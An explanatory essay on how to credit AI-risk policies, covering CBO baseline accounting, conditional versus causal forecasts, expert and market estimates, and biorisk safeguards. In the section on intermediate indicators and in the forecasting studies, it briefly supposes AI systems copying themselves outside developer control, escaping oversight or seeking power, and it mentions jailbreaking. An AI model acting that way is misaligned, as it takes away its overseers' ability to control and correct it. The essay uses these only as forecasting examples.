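The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives Congress nonpartisan budget estimates, has a routine for judging projections after policy has changed. Each year CBO publishes a baseline, a current-policy estimate that shows federal spending, revenue and deficits for the next decade if current laws generally stay in place. CBO says in *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* that baseline projections "are not predictions" and serve as a benchmark for measuring the effects of proposed laws.

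Even a "current law" baseline requires some interpretation. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* notes that CBO assumes certain expiring programs will continue and that annually approved spending will grow with inflation. But these rules are public, and each baseline has a date. CBO's February 2026 baseline includes laws in place on January 14, 2026, and trade policy as of November 20, 2025 (CBO 2026).

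When the actual figures arrive, CBO can divide the difference by cause. In January 2001 it projected a surplus of $5.6 trillion for the years 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran a deficit of about $6.2 trillion. CBO (2011) explained the swing like this:

| | Trillions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Surplus projected in January 2001 | +5.6 |
| Effect of new laws | −8.5 |
| Economic and technical changes | −3.3 |
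| Expected result | −6.2 |

If read as a forecast, CBO's baseline was wrong by almost $12 trillion. A breakdown of that difference attributes 72% to laws that Congress passed later, including tax cuts and higher spending. The rest came from an economy that differed from CBO's forecast and from "technical" factors, a category for everything else.

CBO warned that the split was only a very rough approximation. It estimated each law's effect when the law passed and never revised that entry. For example, it first estimated that the 2008 bank rescue would cost $189 billion, but by 2011 it expected $19 billion. The table still counts the full $189 billion as legislation and the later reduction as a technical change. CBO said that for most laws, nobody can identify the actual effect afterward.

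The categories used to classify errors can also mislead. RealClearMarkets' commentary *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) called CBO forecasts "almost always wrong" and cited a miss of about $330 billion in revenue for fiscal 2025. CBO (2026) had already adjusted that figure for new laws, but not for the tariffs that the Trump administration imposed without legislation. By convention, CBO counts the effects of such actions as projection errors because they are often hard to separate from other causes. Without customs duties, the miss falls to $216 billion, or 4% of revenue, compared with an average of 6% in past years. The commentary's criticism is fair for the remaining $216 billion, which was a real error, but not for the tariffs.

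The same convention affects the ten-year figures. CRFB's *The February 2026 CBO Baseline* (2026) shows that new laws raised projected deficits for 2026 to 2035 by $3.4 trillion, while technical changes, mostly tariffs, lowered them by $2.7 trillion. The tariffs were one of the largest policy changes of the period, but they are counted as technical changes rather than policy changes.

### What an AI estimate would need

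An adviser could keep similar accounts for AI risk, starting with a dated baseline. Suppose A's current-policy estimate is 20% by 2040, given the laws and company practices of January 1, 2027. Three years later A's estimate is 12%, and A explains the change:

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Estimate in January 2027 | 20 |
| New laws | −5 |
| Agency actions and company practices | −2 |
| Faster AI progress than expected | +3 |
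| Better methods for controlling AI | −4 |
| Estimate in January 2030 | 12 |

An official who saw only that A's estimate fell from 20% to 12% might credit the new laws with all 8 points, though A credits them with 5. The official could also underestimate the laws: if AI progress had added 10 points instead of 3, A's estimate would have fallen only to 19%, and the laws would have looked almost useless even though they removed the same 5 points.

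This requires a record of every policy that changed, with its date and the effect A expected at the time. Writing the estimate down early stops A from giving a favored law more credit later. Actions by agencies and companies should have a separate line, since CBO's treatment of tariffs shows how the effect of a large policy can otherwise be counted as forecast error.

Unlike CBO, which learns the actual deficit every year, A never learns the actual risk. The table therefore explains why A's opinion changed, but it doesn't show that the opinion was ever right. To show that, A needs *intermediate indicators*, which are events short of catastrophe that will clearly either happen or not by a stated date, and about which A and the skeptic make different predictions.

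For example, A might give a 70% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will copy itself to outside computers and run there for a month without its developer's permission, while the skeptic might give 20%. An observer who began with no preference between them should give A a 78% chance of being the better forecaster if this happens and a 27% chance if it doesn't. Either result is far more informative than reaching 2040 without a disaster, which would move A's chance only from 50% to 49%.

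Policy can spoil indicators too. A new security law might prevent the escape, which would leave the disagreement between A and the skeptic unresolved. The best indicators, like the fatality rate of Covid, measure the danger itself and don't depend much on the response. For AI, testers could measure what models attempt in a sealed laboratory with the usual safeguards switched off. Where that isn't possible, A can state the chance of the event with and without the law, and the observer can use whichever applies.

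Accurate predictions about indicators would not test the last step, from those indicators to a catastrophe. The CDC's Ebola model matched two weeks of case reports but was much less reliable over five months. An adviser who correctly predicts that AI systems will escape in 2028 could still be wrong about whether escaped systems will cause a catastrophe.

### Who gets credit for prevention

Officials who act on a warning also have to justify doing so to voters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded relief after a disaster. If relief rose from $1 to $10 a person in a county, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

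Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over the next four years and about $15 in total. These are averages over past projects, so the next project might prevent less. From 1985 to 2004 the US federal government spent about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" found that US voters reward spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. One possible explanation is that voters can't see how bad a flood would have been without the levee. The paper did not test this directly, and its data gave more support to another explanation. Voters rewarded only relief that went straight to individuals, such as payments to farmers, and not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. A law to prevent an AI catastrophe would face both problems,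 since its benefit is invisible and goes to everyone. Its burdens, such as a delayed product, are easy to see and fall on particular companies.

An official who cares only about reelection would therefore wait for an accident and then respond generously. However, in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief, and 20% preferred the reverse. Most still favored prevention after reading arguments for relief. Respondents did not have to pay for the prevention they favored, but the researchers also found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as others.

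Both studies could be right if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it, because a new levee gets less news coverage than a flood. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation but haven't proved it. If they are right, an official who passes an AI law should announce the estimated risk without the law at the same time, while the danger is still in the news. If the official waits until 2040 to explain what the law prevented, the explanation will sound like an excuse. Officials may also misjudge what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention.

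## Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a policy

An official who says that a law will cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 5% is claiming that the law causes the reduction. That claim could be wrong even if a careful forecaster supplied both numbers, because the forecaster may have imagined *learning* that the government had passed the law rather than *imposing* the law on the world as it is.

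A falling barometer is a reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain. Similarly, news that a legislature had passed an emergency AI law would suggest that something had frightened the legislators. A forecaster might become more worried on hearing it, even if they thought the law was excellent.

The conditional probability P(catastrophe | law) describes what to believe after learning that a law has passed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a separate notation for imposing something. P(catastrophe | do(law)) is the probability of catastrophe if somebody puts the law in place whatever the circumstances, leaving everything that came before it unchanged. The *effect of a policy* is the difference between two imposed figures:

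**effect of the law = P(catastrophe | do(no law)) − P(catastrophe | do(law))**

Adviser A's removable risk of 15 points is the law's effect only if A estimated the 20% and the 5% by imagining governments forced to take each course.

### A law that halves the risk and looks harmful

Suppose an adviser thinks that two kinds of world are equally likely. In the dangerous kind, advanced AI is hard to control, and the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a certain law and 15% with it. In the safe kind, the risk is 4% without the law and 2% with it. Legislatures tend to act when they see alarming signs, so they pass the law in 80% of dangerous worlds and 20% of safe ones. Out of 200 worlds, half of each kind, the adviser would expect:

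| | Worlds with the law | Catastrophes among them | Worlds without the law | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 12 | 20 | 6 |
| Safe | 20 | 0.4 | 80 | 3.2 |
| Total | 100 | 12.4 | 100 | 9.2 |

The risk given a law is 12.4%, and the risk given no law is 9.2%. A legislator who compared these two figures would vote against a law that halves the risk in both kinds of world. The comparison misleads because 80 of the 100 worlds with the law are dangerous, versus 20 of the 100 without it. Statisticians call this *confounding*. Similarly, hospital patients die more often than people at home because they are sicker to begin with.

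To find the effect, the adviser has to put the law into all 200 worlds. That gives 15 catastrophes in the dangerous half and 2 in the safe half, or 8.5% overall. Taking the law away everywhere gives 30 and 4, or 17%. The law therefore removes 8.5 percentage points of risk. The two calculations for the law differ only in how much weight they give each kind of world:

P(catastrophe | law) = **80%** × 15% + **20%** × 2% = 12.4%

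P(catastrophe | do(law)) = **50%** × 15% + **50%** × 2% = 8.5%

The size of the distortion depends on how closely adoption follows danger. The law's true effect is 8.5 points in every row below.

| Share of dangerous worlds that pass the law | Share of safe worlds that pass it | Risk given the law | Risk given no law | What the law seems to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 8.5% | 17% | Remove 8.5 points |
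| 60% | 40% | 9.8% | 14.4% | Remove 4.6 points |
| 72% | 28% | 11.4% | 11.3% | Almost nothing |
| 80% | 20% | 12.4% | 9.2% | Add 3.2 points |
| 20% | 80% | 4.6% | 24.8% | Remove 20.2 points |

The last row shows that the error can also make a law look more effective than it is. This could happen if legislatures work best in the same worlds where companies are careful, because some of the law's apparent effect would then come from the companies' caution.

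The distinction also limits the earlier rule that the risk without a response can't be higher than the overall forecast divided by the chance of no response. That ceiling applies only to the conditional figure. Suppose a law worked perfectly, and it passed in every dangerous world and in no safe one. The overall forecast would be 2% and the chance of no law 50%, so the ceiling would be 4%. Yet if somebody prevented the law from passing anywhere, the risk would be 17%. Before taking comfort from a low forecast and an even chance of a response, an official should ask whether governments are expected to respond where the danger is greatest.

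### Lowering a risk and finding out about it

Ord drew the same distinction in *The Precipice Revisited*. He called the fall in climate risk from lower expected emissions causal, and the fall from new evidence about the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide evidential. When he wrote *The Precipice*, the IPCC thought that doubling carbon dioxide would probably warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, with about a 1 in 6 chance of something higher. The IPCC has since narrowed that range to 2.5 to 4°C.

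The passage of a law can both change the risk and reveal information about it. In the example, the risk without a law is 17% before anyone knows what the legislature will do. News that the law has passed raises the chance that the world is dangerous from 50% to 80%, which puts the risk without the law at 24.8%. The law then halves it to 12.4%. The adviser's all-things-considered forecast before the vote was 10.8%, so the headline forecast rises by 1.6 points on the day the law passes, even though the law halves the risk. To explain such changes, the adviser would need to report the law's effect separately from what its passage revealed.

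Some people doubt that anyone can estimate a causal effect on AI risk. Malcolm Sharpe, in a reader comment on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, pointed out that policymakers need a causal estimate and that it is unclear how p(doom) handles causes. He argued that forecasters can get a sensible baseline for asteroid risk by leaving out human activity. If they instead assumed that people would deflect any incoming asteroid, the risk would look close to zero, but it would be wrong to conclude that deflection is unnecessary. He argued that AI has no clean "no mitigation" baseline, because AI would not exist without human activity and companies make it more controllable as part of making a good product. Sharpe concluded that probabilities are useless here.

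A legislature deciding on one law needs to compare the expected world with the law in force and the expected world without it, with companies behaving in each as they would under those rules. It doesn't need to consider a world without any safety work.

### What forecasters meant by "if"

In several studies from 2022 and 2023, forecasters gave conditional estimates of AI risk. AI has advanced so far since then that the estimates are mostly of historical interest, but they show how easily people confuse what they would learn about the risk from a policy being adopted with the policy's effect on that risk.

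In April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median skeptic ended with a 0.12% estimate of human extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI by 2100. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk, so part of the fall came from a change in the expected response.

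The researchers then named possible events before 2030 and asked each participant for the risk "conditional on" the event happening. They acknowledge that participants could read this as asking either what the event itself would do to the risk or what to believe in a world where it had happened. From the written explanations, they thought most participants read it the second way. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore decline to say whether participants thought a given event would be good or bad in itself. In their example, a forecaster who would be more worried after the US passed a set of AI rules might still think the rules help, because their passage would suggest that AI had developed in alarming ways.

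The median estimates of the worried group were:

| Event by 2030 | Risk by 2100 if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| An enforced international pause in AI development of at least six months | 9% | 22% |
| An international AI safety body that includes the US and China | 17% | 22% |
| At least four of 12 proposed US AI policies in effect | 20% | 23% |
| A US requirement to test AI systems before deployment | 21% | 21% |
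| Two escalating AI disasters, forecast in about 10 minutes | 37% | 23% |
| The same disasters, forecast in about an hour | 17% | 23% |

The researchers calculated the right-hand column from each participant's other answers, so errors in those answers carry over.

The first row does not show that a pause would remove 13 points of risk. The median worried participant gave such a pause only a 5% chance, and it would require rival governments to cooperate and enforce an agreement. A world where they could do that would probably be safer even without the pause. For the testing requirement, the figures may instead hide a benefit. Participants may have thought the requirement useless, or they may have thought it useful but also a sign of trouble, with the two effects cancelling out as they nearly do in the third row of the two-worlds table. We can't tell which from the figures.

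The question about disasters shows the same tension most clearly. It described an AI-caused event that kills at least 10,000 people or does $1 billion of damage, followed within three years by one about ten times as bad. Such events would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but they would also push governments to act. Given these disasters, the worried group's estimate rose when they had ten minutes to think and fell when they had an hour. One plausible reason is that the extra time let them consider how governments would respond, though with 11 people the medians could easily shift by chance. The skeptics' median rose from 0.1% to 1.3% in the hour-long version, because they would see a pair of disasters mainly as evidence that they had underestimated AI.

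One worried participant made a subtler inference when asked about a year of explosive economic growth. He reasoned that if humanity had lived through such a year, it had probably already survived the arrival of very powerful AI, so he lowered his estimate. A risk estimate conditional on any policy that takes years to adopt can fall for the same reason. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, half of it before 2035. If governments sign a treaty in 2035, the catastrophe hasn't happened by then, and the remaining risk is 10 out of 90, or about 11%. The treaty would appear to reduce the risk by 9 points even if it did nothing.

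The events are also correlated. In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute noted that AI is more likely to be able to write and release new AI by itself in a world where testers find AI seeking power. The researchers had not asked how the events were correlated, so they couldn't tell how participants would react to several of them occurring together.

A second project by the institute, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, looked for the events that would be most informative about AI risk. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees* and turned their answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters and 11 experts then estimated how some of the events in these questions would change the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100, though only four to six experts answered each question. The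 researchers did not require the links between events and extinction to be causal, which is reasonable when the aim is to find warning signs.

One of the events was a failure, by 2070, to build any artificial general intelligence that is both capable and aligned. On average, learning of that failure would lower the superforecasters' estimate of extinction by about a fifth. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the failure as a sign that nobody had built general intelligence of any kind. Blocking alignment research would not make anyone safer, but a reader who mistook this link for an effect could conclude that it would.

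The experts, who started at 17% on average, would almost double their estimate if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of voting, travel or their bank accounts by 2030. The largest increase was among the superforecasters, whose average estimate would rise 23-fold if AI killed over a million people and experts then judged that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the danger, though one strong opinion contributed a lot to that increase. Because the question stated that the response had failed, forecasters couldn't assume the disaster would lead to better laws.

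McCaslin and colleagues also caution, more generally, that nobody knows whether people make accurate conditional forecasts. Several participants contradicted themselves at first. For example, someone might put the overall risk at 1%, the chance of an event at 50%, and the risk if that event happens at 5%, which implies an overall risk of at least 2.5%.

### A workshop that tested named policies

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute used conditional forecasts to compare policies. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts met for two days, and five or six of them answered a typical question. One policy they considered would restrict APIs, the connections through which software calls an AI model, so that a model could not use them to improve itself. The group estimated a 90% chance of this kind of self-improvement without the restrictions,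 67% with them, and 60% if the US also banned the open release of powerful models. They put the chance of API restrictions by 2027 at 7%.

Metaculus concluded that raising the chance of such a policy could have a large impact. If the 23-point gap is the effect of the restrictions, making them 10 points more likely would cut the chance of self-improvement by 2.3 points. But the gap could be smaller than the effect, because governments might restrict APIs only after seeing AI come close to improving itself. It could also be larger, if only unusually careful governments would adopt the restrictions.

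Another of the workshop's results shows that adoption does depend on danger. Participants gave a 30% chance that the US would limit the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a "moderate catastrophe" happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. If the probability of the catastrophe had been 50% to begin with, learning that the US had adopted the limits would have raised it to 75%. The definition of "moderate catastrophe" strengthened this link by including only disasters that governments had noticed, since a senior leader of the US, UK, France, Russia or China had to have publicly expressed concern.

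### Betting on policies

Some economists hope that markets will do better than small panels. In a *conditional prediction market*, traders might buy a ticket that pays one dollar if a certain law passes and an AI system escapes its developer's control by 2030. If the law doesn't pass, they get their money back. The price should settle near the probability of an escape given the law, and a second market can give the probability without it. The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2000 that governments choose policies this way, a system he calls futarchy. Voters would decide which outcomes they want, and governments would use markets to predict which policies achieve them.

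Critics object that prices in conditional markets do not measure the effect of a decision. The blogger Dynomight gives the example of Tesla's board consulting such a market on whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders might expect a low share price after a firing simply because the board would be most likely to fire Musk when the company was already in trouble.

If traders could bet on catastrophe itself in the two-worlds example, tickets would trade at 12.4 cents with the law and 9.2 cents without it, and a government that followed the market would reject the law. This would happen even if traders knew that the law halves the risk, as long as they didn't know which world was real. A trader who sold tickets at the causal figure of 8.5 cents would expect to lose money, because the sale stands only if the law passes, and the ticket is then worth 12.4 cents on average.

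Defenders reply that the distortion arises only when the decision reveals something traders don't know. If traders knew which world they were in, the prices would be 15 cents with the law and 30 without it in the dangerous world, or 2 and 4 cents in the safe one, and both pairs favor the law. If legislators knew no more than traders, the prices would be 8.5 and 17 cents, which are the correct figures. Hanson therefore proposes letting insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and making the decision soon after trading.

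Both sides could accept this reasoning and still disagree about how much a particular decision reveals. A company board's vote reveals little if the board relies on that day's market prices and has no secret information. The passage of an AI law can reveal more, because it may take years and follow classified briefings and perhaps an accident that both prompts the law and shows how dangerous AI has become. For such laws the critics have the stronger argument, and officials should not treat the gap between two market prices as the law's effect.

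### Getting closer to the effect

One remedy is to settle some decisions by lottery, say 5%, and count only the bets on those. A law decided by lottery would pass equally often in dangerous and safe worlds, so the prices would reflect its effect. But 95% of the bets would be void, which leaves traders little reason to do research. And no legislature would, or should, let a lottery reject a law that might prevent a catastrophe. Randomizing makes more sense for smaller measures. A regulator could draw lots to choose which AI companies get surprise inspections, then compare security failures in the two groups. That would measure the effect of inspections on security failures, but someone would still have to judge how much those failures affect the risk of catastrophe.

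A forecaster can also condition on a decision that was nearly random, by comparing the risk if a bill passes by one vote with the risk if it fails by one vote. Worlds where the bill narrowly passes should be much like worlds where it narrowly fails, but the answer applies only to worlds where the vote is close. If dangerous worlds produce close votes three times as often as safe ones, the estimates would be about 11.8% with the law and 23.5% without it. These correctly show the law halving the risk, but they overstate how many percentage points it would remove on average. Party leaders also try not to hold votes that they will narrowly lose, so narrow defeats may be unusual in other ways.

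The simplest approach is to ask directly what the risk would be if a law took effect on January 1, with everything before that date unchanged, and what it would be if the law did not take effect. The economist Jason Abaluck has remarked that such counterfactual forecasts matter more for decisions than conditional ones. However, nobody can fully check them, whereas anyone can score a conditional forecast when its condition comes true.

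An adviser can make a direct estimate easier to examine by showing the chance of each kind of world and the risk in each, with and without the law. A skeptic can then dispute any of these inputs, and the average follows from them, as it did for the 17% and 8.5%. The adviser should separate worlds by circumstances that exist before the law takes effect, such as how hard AI is to control, because separating them by what happens afterward would hide some of the benefit. For example, if a law works by preventing accidents, comparing only worlds with the same number of accidents would make it look useless.

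### A law passed and a law enforced

Using the do-notation also requires an adviser to specify what the government is imposing. Legislators can pass a law, but a with-policy estimate assumes that the law is also carried out. Suppose that the law in the two-worlds example works only if regulators enforce it, which they do 60% of the time in either kind of world. Passing the law then lowers the risk from 17% to 11.9% (60% of 8.5% plus 40% of 17%). This is a reduction of 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 points if the law were always enforced.

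The vote reduces risk more if regulators concentrate enforcement where the danger is greatest. With enforcement in 80% of dangerous worlds and 40% of safe ones, the average is still 60%, but the risk falls to 10.6%.

Comparing places that enforce a law with places that don't would bring back the original problem. The same problem appeared in the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial of heart drugs that began in the 1960s. Among men given a placebo, about 15% of those who took their pills faithfully died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who did not. The pills contained no drug, so the gap must have come mostly from other differences between the men. Countries that enforce AI laws well may likewise have better-run companies and more capable officials, both of which would have lowered the risk anyway.

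For this reason, trial researchers usually compare everyone assigned a drug with everyone assigned a placebo, whether or not they took it. The equivalent for a legislature is the 5.1 points that the vote removes. The 8.5 points are useful for deciding how much to spend on enforcement. If hiring more inspectors raised the chance of enforcement from 60% to 80% in both kinds of world, it would remove another 1.7 points.

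## Expert estimates of how much risk policy could remove

A few studies have asked the same people to estimate the risk with and without some protective action, so a reader can calculate how much risk they think the action would remove. The results are rough, and an adviser can make the same reduction look large or small depending on how they state it.

### Three ways to state one reduction

Suppose a policy would cut the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills a million people from 0.4% to 0.1%. An adviser could say that the policy removes:

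- 0.3 percentage points of risk;
- three quarters of the risk;
- 3,000 expected deaths a year, because 0.4% of a million is 4,000 and 0.1% is 1,000.

An official who hears only "0.3 points" may drop the policy as too small to matter, although a road safety law that saved 3,000 lives a year would count as a great success. An official who hears only "three quarters" can't tell how small the risk was to begin with. Adviser A's law also removes three quarters of the risk, but it cuts the risk from 20% to 5%, which is 50 times as many percentage points. The figure of 3,000 deaths a year is an average. The policy would make no difference in about 997 years out of 1,000 and would save a million people in each of the other three, so an official who hears only the average may wrongly expect the benefit to show up in annual statistics.

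Expected deaths also depend on a guess about how many people the epidemic would kill. But of these measures, only expected deaths reflect whether a policy makes a catastrophe milder. A vaccine stockpile that halved the death toll without preventing any epidemics would remove no percentage points of risk.

The reduction in percentage points also depends on the period. Over ten years, the policy in the example would cut the risk from about 3.9% to 1%, or by 2.9 points instead of 0.3, but the share removed stays at about three quarters.

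### The Delphi study

The largest set of paired estimates comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the study of 272 experts. Press coverage gave the experts' business-as-usual figures but not the figures paired with them. The study used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three. The results came out in June 2026.

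The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to September 2030. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 respondents. For each of those risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or comparable harm to things that are hard to measure, such as democracy or privacy.

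The experts made their estimates under two scenarios. In the "business as usual" scenario, organizations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations." In the "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI." The first gives a current-policy estimate, and the second gives a with-policy estimate for an unspecified policy.

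The average chance of catastrophe for five of the risks was:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Points removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 | 43% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 7 | 39% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 | 58% |

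The shares are approximate because Saeri and colleagues rounded the figures for the second scenario. "Dangerous capabilities" covers systems with abilities, such as deception or hacking, that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems.

Mitigation lowers the estimated risks from dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics by about the same number of percentage points. It removes less than half of the risk from dangerous capabilities, leaving 12%, and more than half of the risk from competitive dynamics, leaving 7%. An official who looked only at the point reductions would miss these differences.

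Experts estimated that under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five still had more than a 10% chance, and all 24 had at least 5%. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat 10% over five years as intolerable, so governments should do more than the pragmatic minimum. They also call 10% a descriptive reference level and note that a small change in the definitions of harm could move some risks across it.

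The mitigation scenario was deliberately vague, because specifying a budget, such as a percentage of GDP, might have fixed experts' attention on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. But one expert may have pictured a few voluntary tests and another a licensing system, so a legislature can't learn from the table what any particular law would do. The word "cost-effective" adds to the problem because it assumes that the efforts give good value, so even an expert who thought that most AI regulation is useless would have had to imagine some that works.

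Another limit is that larger risks have more room to fall. If mitigation removed the same share of every risk, the largest would lose the most points without being any easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't separate this effect from a real belief that some risks are more manageable. Starting size may not fully explain the differences, though, because competitive dynamics began about five points below dangerous capabilities and dropped just as far.

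The figures can't be added together either, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The five business-as-usual figures sum to 94%, but if the same disasters lie behind all five, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%. The experts never estimated that combined chance, so nobody can work out how far mitigation would reduce it.

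### Why the figures are so high

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, and even the highest is about one-sixtieth of the Delphi study's 21.5%. Most of the gap is probably due to how catastrophe was defined, since the tournaments counted events that kill around 800 million people and the Delphi study counted events that kill one million or cost $100 billion.

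The newest survey by the Forecasting Research Institute supports that explanation. Its median expert put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at no more than 1%. The experts gave a smaller event, causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a 62% chance by 2050 and roughly a 15% chance by 2031. That is much closer to the Delphi results, although 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

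Damage may reach $100 billion without a disaster. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. Added together, those losses would pass $100 billion within five years. Much of this crime doesn't depend on AI, but a Delphi expert who counted accumulated fraud could have put a high probability on "catastrophe" without expecting anything the public would call catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion after pilot tests because it had been $10 billion, and some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

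The choice of respondents also matters. The panel consisted of AI risk specialists, some of whom had volunteered, rating the dangers in their own field. In earlier studies, subject experts often gave extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

If the experts exaggerated the risk by the same factor with and without mitigation, the share of risk removed is still right, but the number of percentage points is too high. For example, if every figure is ten times too high, mitigation would cut the risk from dangerous capabilities from 2.15% to 1.2%, which is still a 44% reduction but only about one percentage point. Nobody knows whether experts exaggerate both scenarios equally, but "a little under half" is probably safer to repeat than "10 points."

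### Two named safeguards against an epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) named specific policies. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters about large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, and the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028.

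The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if LLMs matched a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. In a separate question, which assumed that AI had enabled half of a group of non-experts to produce live influenza virus, the experts' median estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% with safeguards in place.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes two measures. Companies would have to keep the weights of the most advanced models (the numbers that make a model work) private and protect the models against "jailbreaking" (tricking them into ignoring their safety rules). Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% is for both measures together, so it doesn't show what either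 would do alone.

The safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of the 1.25% risk, or 68% of it. They also remove about nine tenths of the 0.95 points that AI had added. The 68% is the right figure for a health ministry that cares about epidemics from any human cause, while nine tenths suits a regulator asking how much of the harm from AI it can prevent.

Readers of a summary that gives the 1.5% and then the 0.4% may subtract one from the other and get a reduction of 1.1 points, or 73%. No expert estimated that reduction, because the two figures are based on different assumptions about AI.

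Oddly, a good result on a written test raised the median risk estimate more than hands-on success by half of all non-experts did. Experts may have taken the test result as a sign that AI had become more capable in many other ways, an inference that would not follow if the result were imposed. The difference may also be noise in the medians.

### What happened after the forecasts

Most of the experts thought that LLMs would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and the research group SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, before the study came out. The experts' late forecast also helps explain their low baseline of 0.3%. A risk of 1.5% if LLMs match the virologists is consistent with an overall risk of 0.3% only if the chance of a match is at most 20%.

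The experts' answers implied that the risk should then have been near 1.5%. But later in 2025 the institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event that included $1 trillion in damage. The panel and the questions had changed, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Some respondents may not have known of the test result, and others may have thought that passing a written test matters less than the first panel had assumed.

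*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later trial of hands-on laboratory skill, in which the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt basic tasks. About half, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the rest also had LLMs from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The trial found no significant benefit from AI. About five people (6.6%) in the internet-only group completed all three core tasks, compared with about four (5.2%) in the group with LLMs.

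The forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. After the institute showed them the results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Random assignment made the trial a much better test of cause and effect than any survey, but the models it tested are now well over a year old. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could also have missed a moderate effect.

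Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to estimate the risk if a repeat with newer models found a larger effect. The median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of novices with LLMs succeeded, against 5% without, and 1.3% if half of those with LLMs succeeded. The second figure is close to the first panel's 1.25% for a world where AI had enabled half of non-experts, though the tasks were different. The two panels therefore roughly agree about how dangerous such an AI would be, and the main open question is whether it exists yet.

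The safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points of risk a year only if AI has already given many people this ability. If the total risk is 0.2%, they can't remove more than 0.2 points. A government that saw a 10% chance that many people already have the ability, and expected almost no benefit otherwise, would estimate that the safeguards remove about 0.085 points a year on average. It might still want them early, since a screening law takes time to pass and implement.

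### Converting the risk into expected deaths

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses similar probabilities to estimate deaths from epidemics that a lone attacker or a very small group causes deliberately. Its model multiplies estimates of how many people could attempt an attack, how many would, how often an attempt would start an epidemic, and how many people would die.

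| | Without AI help | With substantial AI help and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year | 0.15% | 1% |
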